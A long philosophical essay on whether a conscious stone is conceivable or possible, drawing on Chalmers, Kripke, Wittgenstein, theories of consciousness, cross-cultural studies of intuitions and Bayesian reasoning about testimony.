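A conscious stone looks more like the golden mountain. We have an idea of a stone and an idea of feeling cold, and combining them doesn't seem to contradict any definition of "stone". But people can combine ideas that they don't fully understand. A child who knows little geometry may suppose that a triangle drawn on flat paper has two right angles, which is impossible.

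In 1993 Stephen Yablo proposed a more exact test. According to *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, he held that we are justified in judging something possible if we can imagine a world that we take to make it true. This requires more than supposing, since a mathematician can suppose that there is a largest prime, in order to derive a contradiction, without imagining a world that contains one. To pass Yablo's test, we would have to imagine a particular situation, such as a pebble feeling the cold on a winter beach, and judge that a stone is conscious in it.

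Peter van Inwagen objects that we can't imagine far-fetched situations in enough detail to show that they are possible. We picture the pebble and add that it feels cold, but we leave out everything that might explain how it could, and we might find that we couldn't fill this in. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of Yablo's criterion and argues that van Inwagen's objection also threatens everyday judgements. For example, a woman who has missed her train thinks she could have caught it, though she hasn't imagined every movement of her legs.

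The comparison only slightly supports the claim that a conscious stone is possible, because the woman has evidence besides her imagination. She has caught trains before and seen other people catch them. Nobody has an undisputed example of a conscious stone, so imagining one is the only evidence that it is possible.

### Chalmers's four kinds of conceivability

David Chalmers argued in 2002 that philosophers had used "conceivable" in several senses. He distinguishes what seems conceivable at first glance from what is conceivable on ideal reflection, where no better reasoning could overturn the verdict. *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* gives the example "There is a flying pig", which is conceivable at first glance and almost certainly on ideal reflection too.

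Chalmers also distinguishes negative from positive conceivability. A statement is negatively conceivable if we can't rule it out by reasoning alone. It is positively conceivable if we can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. The two distinctions together give four things someone might mean by calling a conscious stone conceivable.

| | At first glance | On ideal reflection |
|---|---|---|
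| Negative | I have noticed no contradiction in it | No reasoning could reveal a contradiction in it |
| Positive | I seem to imagine a situation in which a stone is conscious | I can imagine one, any missing details could be filled in, and no reasoning could show that I had misdescribed it |

An idea can be impossible even if no one has noticed a contradiction in it. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Mathematicians have found no contradiction in the conjecture or in its denial for centuries. But a mathematical truth holds in every possible situation, so either the conjecture or its denial is impossible.

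Someone who imagines mathematicians announcing a counterexample to the conjecture has imagined only evidence that it is false, because the mathematicians could be wrong. They might mistake this for imagining that the conjecture is false, and people can easily make the same mistake about machines. A film audience that watches a robot beg for its life has imagined a machine that shows every sign of fear, but a machine without experiences might show the same signs. To imagine a conscious robot, the audience has to imagine that the robot feels afraid.

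We can also seem to imagine a situation in detail and still miss a contradiction. Chalmers gives the example of infinitely many grim reapers waiting for a man at noon. In a simplified version, each reaper kills the man instantly if he is still alive when that reaper's turn comes. Reaper *n*'s turn comes 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ hours after noon, so reaper 1's comes at 1 p.m., reaper 2's at 12.30 and reaper 3's at 12.15. Nothing else can kill the man.

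He can't be alive at any moment after noon, because infinitely many reapers would have had their turn by then. But no reaper can have killed him, because for reaper *n* to find him alive, reaper *n* + 1 must already have let him live, which that reaper would never do. So the whole story is impossible, even though each reaper is easy to imagine.

Chalmers thinks such cases are rare, and that when an imagined situation survives careful scrutiny, we have very good evidence that it is possible. His main claim is that any situation that is positively conceivable on ideal reflection is possible.

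This claim is much more plausible than the claim that whatever seems conceivable is possible, but it makes the argument about the stone harder to complete. Most people would grant that a conscious stone is conceivable if this only means that they notice no contradiction. It is much harder to show that no reasoner, however good, could find anything wrong with the idea, and we would probably have to know far more about consciousness than we do to show it.

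Another problem is that we also seem able to conceive of the opposite. Let *C* be the statement that some stone is conscious, and write ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily". A biologist might find it conceivable that consciousness requires a living body in every possible situation, so that □¬*C*. If whatever is conceivable is possible, then ◇□¬*C*. In the standard logic of metaphysical possibility, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so □¬*C* follows, and no stone could be conscious. But if *C* is also conceivable, the same premise implies ◇*C*, which contradicts □¬*C*. Charles Hartshorne used similar reasoning to argue for the existence of God, and an atheist can reverse it in the same way.

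A defender of the argument can reply that the biologist hasn't conceived of □¬*C*. She has imagined a world in which only living things are conscious, which is different from imagining that no other world is possible. But this reply is meant to rule out only one of the two suppositions, so the defender needs a reason for trusting our imagination about stones more than our imagination about what is necessary.

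### Kripke on water, and Chalmers's reply

Saul Kripke gave the best-known reason to doubt that whatever is conceivable is possible. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, someone could coherently suppose that it was something else, and nobody could have refuted her by reasoning alone. But Kripke argued that if water is H₂O, it couldn't have been anything else. If the lakes of some other world held a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical make-up, then on Kripke's view that liquid would look like water but wouldn't be water. So "water is not H₂O" is conceivable but impossible.

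Consciousness might be like water in this respect. If it is in fact a certain kind of activity in living cells, then nothing without living cells could be conscious. We could still imagine a conscious stone, because we can't work out what consciousness is from the meaning of the word.

Chalmers replies that someone who conceives of water not being H₂O has conceived of a real possibility, the world with XYZ in its lakes, but misdescribed it. If we suppose that our own world turns out to be like that, we should conclude that water is XYZ. If we instead accept that water is actually H₂O and ask what the XYZ world would have been like, we should conclude that its lakes contain no water.

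Chalmers calls a statement *S* primarily possible if, for some possible world *w*, *S* is true if *w* turns out to be actual. *S* is secondarily possible if, for some possible world *w*, *S* would have been true if *w* had been actual. Kripke's example, "Water is not H₂O", is primarily possible but not secondarily possible. It doesn't refute Chalmers, because he claims only that primary conceivability guarantees primary possibility.

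Someone who imagines a conscious stone might also be misdescribing a real possibility, but it is hard to see what the correct description would be. A liquid can look like water without being water, but as Kripke pointed out, anything that feels like pain is pain. If there is a possible world in which a stone has a sensation of cold, something in that world is conscious, whichever way we consider that world.

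Some materialists accept that we can conceive of a "zombie", a physical duplicate of a human being that has no experiences, but still deny that zombies are possible. In their view, consciousness is a physical process, so anything with the same physical processes as a conscious person is conscious too. They can also say that a conscious stone is conceivable but impossible because stones lack that process. Chalmers answers that examples like water don't support this kind of gap between what is conceivable and what is possible.

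Another difficulty is that someone who tries to imagine this particular stone being conscious may instead imagine a different object that looks like it, such as one with nerves hidden inside. Kripke argued that a particular wooden table could not have been made of ice, although a table that looked just like it could have been. To conceive of this very stone as conscious, a person probably has to leave its minerals as they are and suppose that it has experiences anyway.

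### Wittgenstein's stone, stove and chair

Kripke and Chalmers disagree about what follows from conceiving of something. Wittgenstein (1953) raises the prior question of whether we have supposed anything definite when we imagine a conscious stone. In §390 of *Philosophical Investigations*, he asks whether one could imagine a stone's having consciousness, and suggests that if anyone can, this may only prove that "such image-mongery is of no interest to us".

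Wittgenstein's reasons come largely from how we use words for sensations. In §281 he writes that we can say something has sensations, or is conscious or unconscious, only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. An imagined critic objects that in a fairy tale a pot can see and hear. Wittgenstein answers that the pot can also talk. The storyteller has given it enough human behaviour for us to follow the story.

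Even so, he thinks it isn't obvious whether "the pot talks" is false or nonsensical, because we have no clear picture of when we would say it of a real pot. He also notes that children say their dolls are in pain, but calls this a secondary use of the word. He asks us to imagine people who pitied only dolls, and it is doubtful that they would have our concept of pain.

In §284 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations. He says we wonder how anyone could even get the idea, and might as well ascribe a sensation to a number. Then he asks us to look at a wriggling fly, and the difficulty disappears. The fly's movements already give the word "pain" a foothold, and we react to them without first working out that the fly has an inner life.

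Wittgenstein also considers a case that seems to suggest that a stone could be conscious. In §283 he imagines being in terrible pain and turning to stone while the pain lasts. This seems easy to imagine from the inside, but he asks in what sense the *stone* would have the pain, and why the pain would need a bearer at all. Imagining that the pain continues does not yet connect it with the stone.

We can't explain "the stove is in pain" just by giving the natural reply that the stove has what I have when I am in pain. In §350 Wittgenstein compares this to explaining "It is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. We originally set the time of day by the sun's position in the sky over a place on Earth, which gives us no way to tell the time on the sun itself. The word "same" explains nothing unless we know what would make it the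 same time in both places. Picturing a grandfather clock on the sun with its hands at five, as Wittgenstein describes in §351, doesn't help either.

He is less dismissive of machines. In §359 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, then whether the human body is such a machine, and answers that it surely comes as close as possible to being one. In §360 he adds that "a machine surely cannot think" is not an empirical statement. It reflects how we use the word "think", which we apply only to human beings and things like them, though we also apply it to dolls and spirits.

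We have less basis for imagining a conscious chair. In §361 Wittgenstein supposes that a chair is thinking to itself and asks whether it does so in one of its parts, in the air around it or nowhere. We feel no need to ask this about a man, but we ask it about the chair because we want to know how the chair is supposed to be like a human being, for example whether its head is at the top of its back.

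By this standard, a chatbot is a better candidate for consciousness than a chair, because it can hold a conversation. But Wittgenstein doesn't specify how much something has to resemble a human being. Two people could accept everything he says and still disagree about whether talking is enough or whether a conscious machine would also have to flinch and cry out.

### Why a picture may give a sentence no use

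Wittgenstein says in §395 that it is unclear how far being able to imagine something ensures that a proposition makes sense. He adds in §396 that we can understand a proposition without imagining anything, just as we can understand it without sketching it. In §397 he says a picture may help us find a further use for a sentence, but it may also come to mind involuntarily and be useless.

Later, in §425, he gives an example of a useful picture. If I wonder how a mechanism fits into a box, a scale drawing may show me how to put it in. An image of a stone with a feeling inside it doesn't help us in a similar way. We don't know what would count as comforting the stone. If someone splits it in half, we don't know whether one pain has stopped, continued or become two.

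Hauptli (2012), in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, emphasises that Wittgenstein is suspicious of what philosophers say about mental processes, not of the processes themselves. Wittgenstein is not claiming that pain is only behaviour, and he does not need to claim that a conscious stone is impossible. If we have given "this stone is conscious" no definite use, we have not yet described anything that could be possible or impossible.

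*Conceivability and possibility* (Berto and Schoonen, 2018) raises a related problem for philosophers who follow Hume. Suppose that conceiving of something means forming a mental picture of it. If the picture represents things only by resembling them, we can conceive of too little for conceiving to tell us much about possibility. A picture of a conscious stone looks exactly like a picture of an unconscious one. We could label the stone conscious, but labels also let us "picture" impossible things, such as a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, by picturing a sheet of paper and labeling it as that proof.

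### How a defender of conceivability can answer

A defender can use Chalmers's account to say that imagining need not involve mental pictures. We can imagine a being that nobody could ever perceive, or two situations that look exactly alike. Chalmers admits that he has no full definition of this kind of imagining, but thinks most people recognise it. Berto and Schoonen argue that if imagination uses neither words nor pictures, Hume's followers need a theory of what it does use.

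The defender can also question the comparison with five o'clock on the sun. The time of day is defined by how a place is turned towards the sun, whereas pain doesn't seem to be defined by anything outside the experience. I know what it is like to feel cold, so I can suppose the stone has an experience like that, even if I could never find out whether it does.

Wittgenstein would object to "I know what it is like". In §293 he imagines that everyone has a box that only they can look into, and calls whatever is inside a "beetle". The boxes might all contain different things, or nothing, without affecting how people use the word. He argues that if "pain" got its meaning only from what each of us finds in our own case, the sensation would be just as irrelevant to how we use that word.

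A better example for the defender is a patient who is given a paralysing drug but too little anaesthetic. She may be in agony during the operation without moving, and we understand what this means. So a thing can be in pain without showing it. Wittgenstein can reply that she is a living human being who would have screamed without the paralysing drug and may describe the pain afterwards, whereas an ordinary stone has never done anything like this.

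The dispute therefore depends on whether we can understand a claim without knowing what would count in its favour, and philosophers still disagree about this. But Wittgenstein's challenge is much stronger against a stone that just lies there than against a machine that talks or a stone like John Duck's, which is said to have answered a question.

### What three theories imply about machines and stones

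Theories of consciousness give more direct answers than imagination does, although each of them is controversial.

| Theory | A machine | An ordinary stone |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious if it has the right organisation | Not conscious, because it lacks that organisation |
| Consciousness needs a living body | Not conscious if it is an ordinary computer; an artificial living thing might be | Not conscious, because it isn't alive |
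| Panpsychism | Its basic constituents have some form of consciousness; the whole machine may or may not | Its basic constituents have some form of consciousness; the whole stone need not |

A functionalist would say that a stone on a beach isn't conscious because it doesn't take in information, remember it and use it to decide what to do. On this view, the stone's material doesn't rule out consciousness. Manufacturers make computer chips from silicon refined from quartz, so the material of a stone could become part of a conscious machine.

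Hilary Putnam, an early defender of functionalism, later argued that stones are harder to exclude than this. Suppose a simple program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A stone warming in the sun has a different temperature in each of four successive minutes. If we label the first and third temperatures "A" and the second and fourth "B", the stone goes through the same sequence. With enough labels, it seems we could find any program in any stone. If running the right program were enough for consciousness, every stone would then be conscious.

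Chalmers and others reply that to run a program, a system must not only go through a sequence of states but also be able to behave differently given different input. A program might go to state C whenever someone presses a key, but the stone would not have changed in a corresponding way. This reply seems right, and it lets functionalists accept conscious machines without accepting conscious stones.

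People who think that consciousness needs a living body deny that stones and ordinary computers are conscious. They can mean different things by "needs". If they mean only that a law of nature ties consciousness to living bodies, stones could have experiences under different laws. If they mean that consciousness is a process in living bodies, as water is H₂O, a conscious stone is impossible even if we can imagine one. Neither view rules out conscious machines, since engineers might one day build a machine that is alive.

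Panpsychism doesn't imply that a stone itself has experiences, though it may seem to be the theory most favourable to conscious stones. In 1890, William James imagined telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence and standing them close together. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. In the same way, many small experiences in one place need not add up to a larger one.

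Panpsychists therefore have to explain which collections of particles are subjects, meaning things that have experiences of their own. They can't easily say that all are, because then the stone, its left half, and the stone together with the beach would all be separate subjects. They also can't say that none are, because human beings have experiences.

One possible answer is that the parts have to affect one another in a sufficiently unified way. The neurons in a brain constantly change one another's activity, while the grains in a stone mostly hold one another in place. On this view, a person is a subject and a stone is not, and whether a machine is a subject depends on how its components interact. A panpsychist who accepts this could answer Wittgenstein's question about what has the experiences in a stone by saying that the particles do, not the stone as a whole.

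## What disagreement between cultures shows about possibility

Whether functionalism or panpsychism is true doesn't depend on whether anyone has imagined a conscious stone. But differences between cultures may still matter if what people can conceive of is evidence about what is possible. Suppose researchers ran the test with the story of the cold stone and found that most people in Osaka said such a stone was possible, while most people in Chicago called the story meaningless. Suppose the comparison sentences also showed that both groups used "meaningless" in the same way.

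We might conclude that nobody's intuitions about stones can be trusted, that people in Osaka have understood something people in Chicago missed, that psychology explains both answers, or even that what is possible differs between the two cities.

### Whether a cultural difference discredits an intuition

Huebner and colleagues used their comparison of Americans and Hong Kong students to question the intuition that groups can't have minds. They suggest that our ideas about what has a mind depend partly on which things we think can act intentionally. Evolution probably pushes everyone towards seeing separate bodies as agents, because we have to recognise mates and threats. But social pressures, which vary between cultures and smaller communities, also shape these ideas. The view that only individuals have minds may therefore seem obvious mainly to Westerners.

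They admit that a general tendency to attribute mental states to something doesn't show that it has them, and they don't conclude that nations or companies have minds.

Their argument resembles one about knowledge in Weinberg, Nichols and Stich's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). Philosophers often test theories of knowledge by describing a case and asking whether the person in it really knows something. Weinberg and colleagues treat every method of this type as a black box that takes in intuitions and produces rules about what we ought to believe. If another group has different intuitions, the same box will produce different rules. We then need a reason to prefer our own rules, and Weinberg and colleagues know of no good one.

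To show that such groups exist, they gave short stories to students at Rutgers University in New Jersey. In one, Bob thinks that Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that someone stole the Buick and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. In another, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he always estimates the temperature correctly, but he doesn't know he can do this. In a variant, the elders of John's community send scientists to rewire his brain in the same way. The table shows how many students said that the person "really knows".

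| Story | Western | East Asian | Indian subcontinent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Jill's car | 17 of 66 (26%) | 13 of 23 (57%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Charles and the rock | 61 of 189 (32%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | not reported |
| John and the elders | 77 of 217 (35%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | not reported |

The differences were significant for Jill's car and for Charles, but not for John. Weinberg and colleagues suggest that East Asian students were more sensitive to whether the community had approved the change. This is a lot to infer from three students in one version and five in the other. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the experiment about Jill's car in 2015 and found no cultural difference.

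The general argument could still hold despite this, because it requires only that some important intuition varies between groups. Egler's *Who's Afraid of Cognitive Diversity?* sets out a more recent version by Edouard Machery. Machery compares these cases to a disagreement between two equally competent people who have no agreed way to find out who is right. He thinks both should suspend judgement.

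Egler, who rejects the argument, distinguishes two reasons for suspending judgement. A woman in Chicago who learns that people in Osaka disagree with her may suspect that her intuition is false, since the two groups can't both be right. She may also suspect that it is irrational, because she would probably have the opposite one if she had grown up in Osaka. Her intuition could be irrational and still be true, if she happened to grow up among people who are right.

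The chance that a person's intuition is false depends on how much the cultures disagree. Suppose researchers ask equally large samples in Osaka and Chicago whether a conscious stone is possible. If everyone in Osaka says yes and everyone in Chicago says no, half of the participants must be wrong. But if 80% in Osaka and 60% in Chicago say yes, the two majorities agree, and 70% of all participants are right if a conscious stone is possible and 30% if it isn't.

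Philosophers disagree about which of these examples is more typical. Joshua Knobe has argued that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly similar across demographic groups. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Machery and Stephen Stich replied that he had relied on a selective sample of the research. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe answered that even the studies they cite show a great deal of agreement. The Hong Kong result fits his description fairly well, since students there, like Americans, attributed conscious states more readily to individuals than to groups, and only the size of that gap differed.

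Even total disagreement between cultures would count against both the intuition that a conscious stone makes sense and the intuition that it doesn't. Anyone arguing from conceivability to possibility would then lose a premise. Huebner and colleagues can therefore use cultural differences to weaken Block's objection to functionalism, but not to show that a nation could be conscious.

### Whether reflection would remove the difference

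Philosophers can reply that quick answers to a questionnaire don't matter. Philip Kitcher suggested a version of this objection to Weinberg and colleagues, who suspect he didn't endorse it himself. On this view, only the intuitions people have after long reflection and discussion count, and by then sensible people may well agree.

Weinberg and colleagues concede that they haven't ruled this out. But they see no evidence that reflection would remove the differences, and they think it might strengthen them. If someone already tends to consider what her community thinks, further reflection may give her more opportunity to do so. The order in which people hear examples and arguments might also affect their conclusions, so two groups could reach opposite conclusions even if the members of each group agreed with one another.

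The objection is stronger for conscious stones than for Bob and Jill, because Chalmers's principle concerns what is conceivable on *ideal* reflection. A survey shows at most what people seem to conceive of at first glance. But nobody has reflected ideally, so the best we can do is look at people who have thought about the matter for a long time.

Highly trained Chinese monks, for example, argued about whether stones have Buddha-nature, and after three centuries they still had not all agreed. The view that they do later gained acceptance, but young monks learned it from teachers who already accepted it, so its success may not show that reflection was leading people to agree.

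Weinberg and colleagues similarly wonder whether philosophy courses teach students to share their professors' intuitions, or whether students with unusual intuitions leave. If philosophers agreed about conscious stones, we therefore could not tell whether reflection had produced that agreement without knowing what happened to the people who disagreed.

### Whether one success outweighs many failures

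Disagreement doesn't always require both sides to suspend judgement, because one side may be able to explain the other's mistake. When a colour-blind man says that two socks match and his sister says they don't, she can explain why he misses the difference. Perhaps people in Osaka can similarly explain why people in Chicago fail to conceive of a conscious stone.

In the early fourth century the Christian writer Lactantius ridiculed the idea that people might live on the other side of the Earth, where rain would have to fall upwards. His failure to conceive of such people was a limit of his imagination, because he assumed that "down" is the same direction everywhere. Once someone explains that things fall towards the Earth's centre, the idea no longer seems absurd, however many people once thought it was.

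An Ojibwe storyteller might help an accountant in Chicago in the same way. The story of John Duck describes a situation in which someone could say that a stone had understood a question, and the accountant may find that he can make sense of this. But he may have been trying to imagine something different, an ordinary stone on a beach that feels the cold without ever showing it. To help him with that, someone would have to explain what connects the feeling to the stone and what happens to the feeling when the stone splits. The stories Hallowell collected don't answer these questions, and the people who told them had no reason to.

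A group may also seem to conceive of something without really doing so, as people do with Chalmers's grim reapers. Most of us can enjoy a story in which a man travels back in time, kills his grandfather, who is still a child, and returns home, although he could then never have been born. The story would be no more coherent if everyone in a society had grown up with it, and a person who found it unintelligible would be right even if nobody else agreed.

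So success at imagining something should outweigh failure when the people who succeed can describe it in a way that others can learn and examine. We can describe people living on the other side of the Earth this way. A report that conscious stones "make sense to us" isn't enough, because it gives an outsider nothing to check. Similarly, "I can't imagine it" is a weaker objection than a contradiction. If the accountant could derive a contradiction from the storyteller's description, he would win the argument, however natural the description seemed to her.

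### Psychological explanations of problem intuitions

Both answers might also have a psychological explanation unrelated to whether they are true. Philosophers have discussed this possibility mainly in relation to what Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain how and why physical processes produce experience. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) added the "meta-problem" of explaining why we think there is a hard problem. People's "problem intuitions" include the thought that we can imagine all the physical processes in a brain without any consciousness. Closer To Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness* notes that Chalmers also mentions intuitions about which things are conscious, which would include intuitions about stones.

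In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, Berent (2023) proposes that two habits of mind produce these intuitions. One is intuitive dualism, the tendency to think of minds as separate from bodies. The other is essentialism, the belief that living things have an innate, unchanging essence, which people tend to locate in the body.

Berent tested this with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black and white room. When Mary finally sees colour, most readers feel that something important has happened to her. Berent reasoned that if people feel this because they regard Mary's experience as non-physical, they should think it is weakly connected with the body. On Berent's own theory, they should think it is strongly connected, because an experience has to affect a person's bodily essence to seem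 transformative.

In five experiments, participants judged whether various states were transformative and whether they would show up in a brain scan. They considered an experience transformative only when it seemed anchored in the body, and they expected such an experience to change the body. The more strongly they connected an experience with the body, the more transformative they thought it was.

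Berent's results count against the idea that people find Mary's experience important because it seems non-physical, but she acknowledges that this idea goes beyond what Chalmers claimed. A dualist can also expect Mary's experience to show up in a brain scan, since most dualists think experiences go together with brain activity and deny only that the brain activity *is* the experience. Berent says her experiments can't settle whether consciousness is separate from the physical.

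If people everywhere think of minds as separable from bodies, they might find it easy to imagine a mind in a stone whether or not a stone could have one. The evidence that people think this way is mixed. When psychologists ask which of a person's traits continue after death, people tend to choose knowledge or desires over hunger or sight. Researchers who asked such questions in six populations, including several non-Western societies, also found this pattern. Yet in every population, most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers. The researchers suggest that people assume by default that all mental states end at death.

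These two findings are compatible. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people say a dead woman still loves her children, and that 5 of those 20, and no one else, say she still gets hungry. Four times as many people then say that love survives death as say that hunger does, but 80 of the 100 think that both stop.

*Does she still love and feel hungry?*, a study of 10,195 people in 24 countries, found much the same thing. Participants tended to separate mind from body, especially if they were religious, but in most countries the most common answer was that everything stops at death. The study concludes that dualism comes from beliefs people acquire from their culture. Berent could reply that she thinks of dualism as a matter of degree, so she never expected all-or-nothing answers. We may also learn little about stones from questions about dead people, because someone who believes that a dead woman no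 longer loves anyone can still easily imagine a stone that does.

The problem intuitions may also vary between cultures. When 39 writers responded to Chalmers, about a quarter of the commentaries discussed whether the intuitions are universal, widespread or limited to certain cultures. Sytsma and Ozdemir argued that they are not widespread, and *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* reaches the same conclusion. Wierzbicka (2019), in *From ‘Consciousness’ to ‘I Think, I Feel, I Know’*, objects that "consciousness" and "experience" are English words with no exact equivalents in other languages, so we should first find terms that all people share.

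In his reply *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020), Chalmers defines problem intuitions as dispositions to make certain judgements, which makes it harder to show that people lack them. A fisherman who has never heard of the Mary thought experiment may have the disposition without ever expressing it, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. But if the intuitions turn out not to be universal, a psychological explanation must also cover why some people don't have them. Irvine notes in another commentary that Chalmers himself required this of a full solution.

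A psychological explanation doesn't show that an intuition is false. Psychologists can explain why people fear snakes, but some snakes are dangerous. An explanation weakens the case for an intuition only if people would have had it whether or not it was true. The same test applies to the people in Chicago. If they reject conscious stones only because our ancestors evolved to look for agents with moving bodies, their failure is no better evidence than a success that comes from intuitive dualism.

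### How much one society's testimony should count

We can make this test more exact with some probabilities. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a conscious stone is possible, and *E* the evidence that a certain society finds one conceivable. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of *H* after learning *E* = odds of *H* before × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

P(*E* | *H*) is the probability that the society finds conscious stones conceivable if they are possible, and P(*E* | not *H*) is the probability that it does so if they are impossible. If conscious stones are impossible in the widest sense, they could never have been possible, so these probabilities express our uncertainty, as when a mathematician says that a conjecture is probably true.

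Suppose we first give *H* a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If both chances are 0.6, we multiply the odds by 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, so the society's testimony doesn't change the probability. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.3, the odds double to 1 to 2 and the probability rises to 33%.

When people find conscious stones conceivable, that is evidence that such stones are possible if people tend to notice what is wrong with an impossible idea. If the idea of a conscious stone contained a contradiction, someone who had heard many stories about such stones might have spotted it. But if conscious stones are impossible in the way that Kripke thought water without hydrogen is, there may be no contradiction to spot. People would then be just as likely to find conscious stones conceivable whether or not they were possible, and their testimony would not be evidence that such stones are possible.

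With chances of 0.6 and 0.3, one society's success in conceiving of conscious stones multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.3, or 2, and another's failure multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. Together they multiply the odds by about 1.14, so the success only slightly outweighs the failure.

Now suppose that conceiving of a conscious stone is difficult, and that people hardly ever seem to conceive of impossible things. Let the chance of a success be 0.1 if *H* is true and 0.01 if it is false. A success then multiplies the odds of *H* by 10, while a failure multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.91. After one success and ten independent failures, the probability of *H* still rises from 20% to 49%. So a success can outweigh many failures, but only if people rarely think they have conceived of something when they haven't. The popularity of contradictory time-travel stories suggests that they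 make this mistake quite often.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the judgments are independent. If ten societies independently found conscious stones conceivable, and each doubled the odds of *H*, the odds would rise by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But a million people in one society count as a single witness if they all learned as children that some stones can feel, and all repeat it. Once we know what the first person says, we can predict what the rest will say whether or not *H* is true, so each further answer multiplies the odds by 1. Counting their answers separately would be like buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it said was true, an example from Wittgenstein.

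Real societies are not quite like this, because some people think for themselves. Someone who examines the teaching they learned adds a little evidence, whether they keep it or reject it. The same is true of people who fail to conceive of conscious stones. If a million Americans fail after learning at school that stones are lifeless, their failures are not a million independent pieces of evidence.

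The views of separate societies may not be independent evidence either. Zhanran in China and Dōgen in Japan drew on the same scriptures, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between Zhanran and an Ojibwe elder who had never heard of Buddhism. If all humans share a bias towards separating minds from bodies, even societies that never had contact could make the same mistake.

### Whether possibility itself differs between peoples

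These calculations assume that there is one fact about whether a conscious stone is possible, and that some societies judge it more reliably than others. The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro described a way of thinking that seems to challenge this. In a 1998 article, he observed that Westerners usually assume a single nature, which different cultures see differently. He argued that many Indigenous peoples of the Americas instead assume that humans and animals share one culture but live in different natures. In this view, jaguars drink beer as people do, but what is beer to a jaguar is blood to us.

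He called this "multinaturalism" and distinguished it from the familiar idea that everyone has their own view of the same world. The Ojibwe myth of the man whose Thunderbird in-laws served him frogs and snakes, which they called beaver, fits his description well.

Viveiros de Castro's claim doesn't imply that a stone could be conscious in the world of the Ojibwe but not in the world of a Chicago accountant. The natures he describes belong to beings with different kinds of body, such as jaguars and humans, and the accountant has the same kind of body as an Ojibwe elder. He was also describing what certain peoples think, and they could be mistaken.

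If what is possible varied with people's intuitions, it would be hard to limit that variation to differences between cultures, because intuitions also differ within them. Weinberg and colleagues questioned adults in downtown New Brunswick, New Jersey, and found large differences between people who had attended college and people who had not. In one story, Jim believes that nicotine alone doesn't cause cancer, and tobacco companies could have faked the evidence for this but didn't. Half of those who hadn't attended college (12 of 24) said that Jim really knows this, compared with 17% of those who had (6 of 35). Weinberg and colleagues call it preposterous that the rich and the poor should have different standards of knowledge. It would be even stranger if whether stones could feel depended on whether the person judging them had attended college.

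A more basic objection is that whether a stone has experiences doesn't depend on who describes it. Whether something is beer may depend partly on who drinks it and what they use it for, and whether a stone counts as a person may depend on how people treat it, as Harvey thinks. But when John Duck bent down to question the stone from the potato patch, neither his courtesy nor any doubts the trader had affected whether the stone heard him or felt anything.

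A defender of many natures could reply that this argument assumes its conclusion, because Duck and the trader each had a different stone in front of them. But then "Duck's stone could hear" and "the trader's stone could not" are both true, and the two men don't disagree. Neither man could decide whether Duck's stone could hear, either. On Viveiros de Castro's account, a jaguar has its own point of view, which doesn't come from the people who talk about it. A conscious stone would have its own point of view too, regardless of what people in Osaka or Chicago could imagine.
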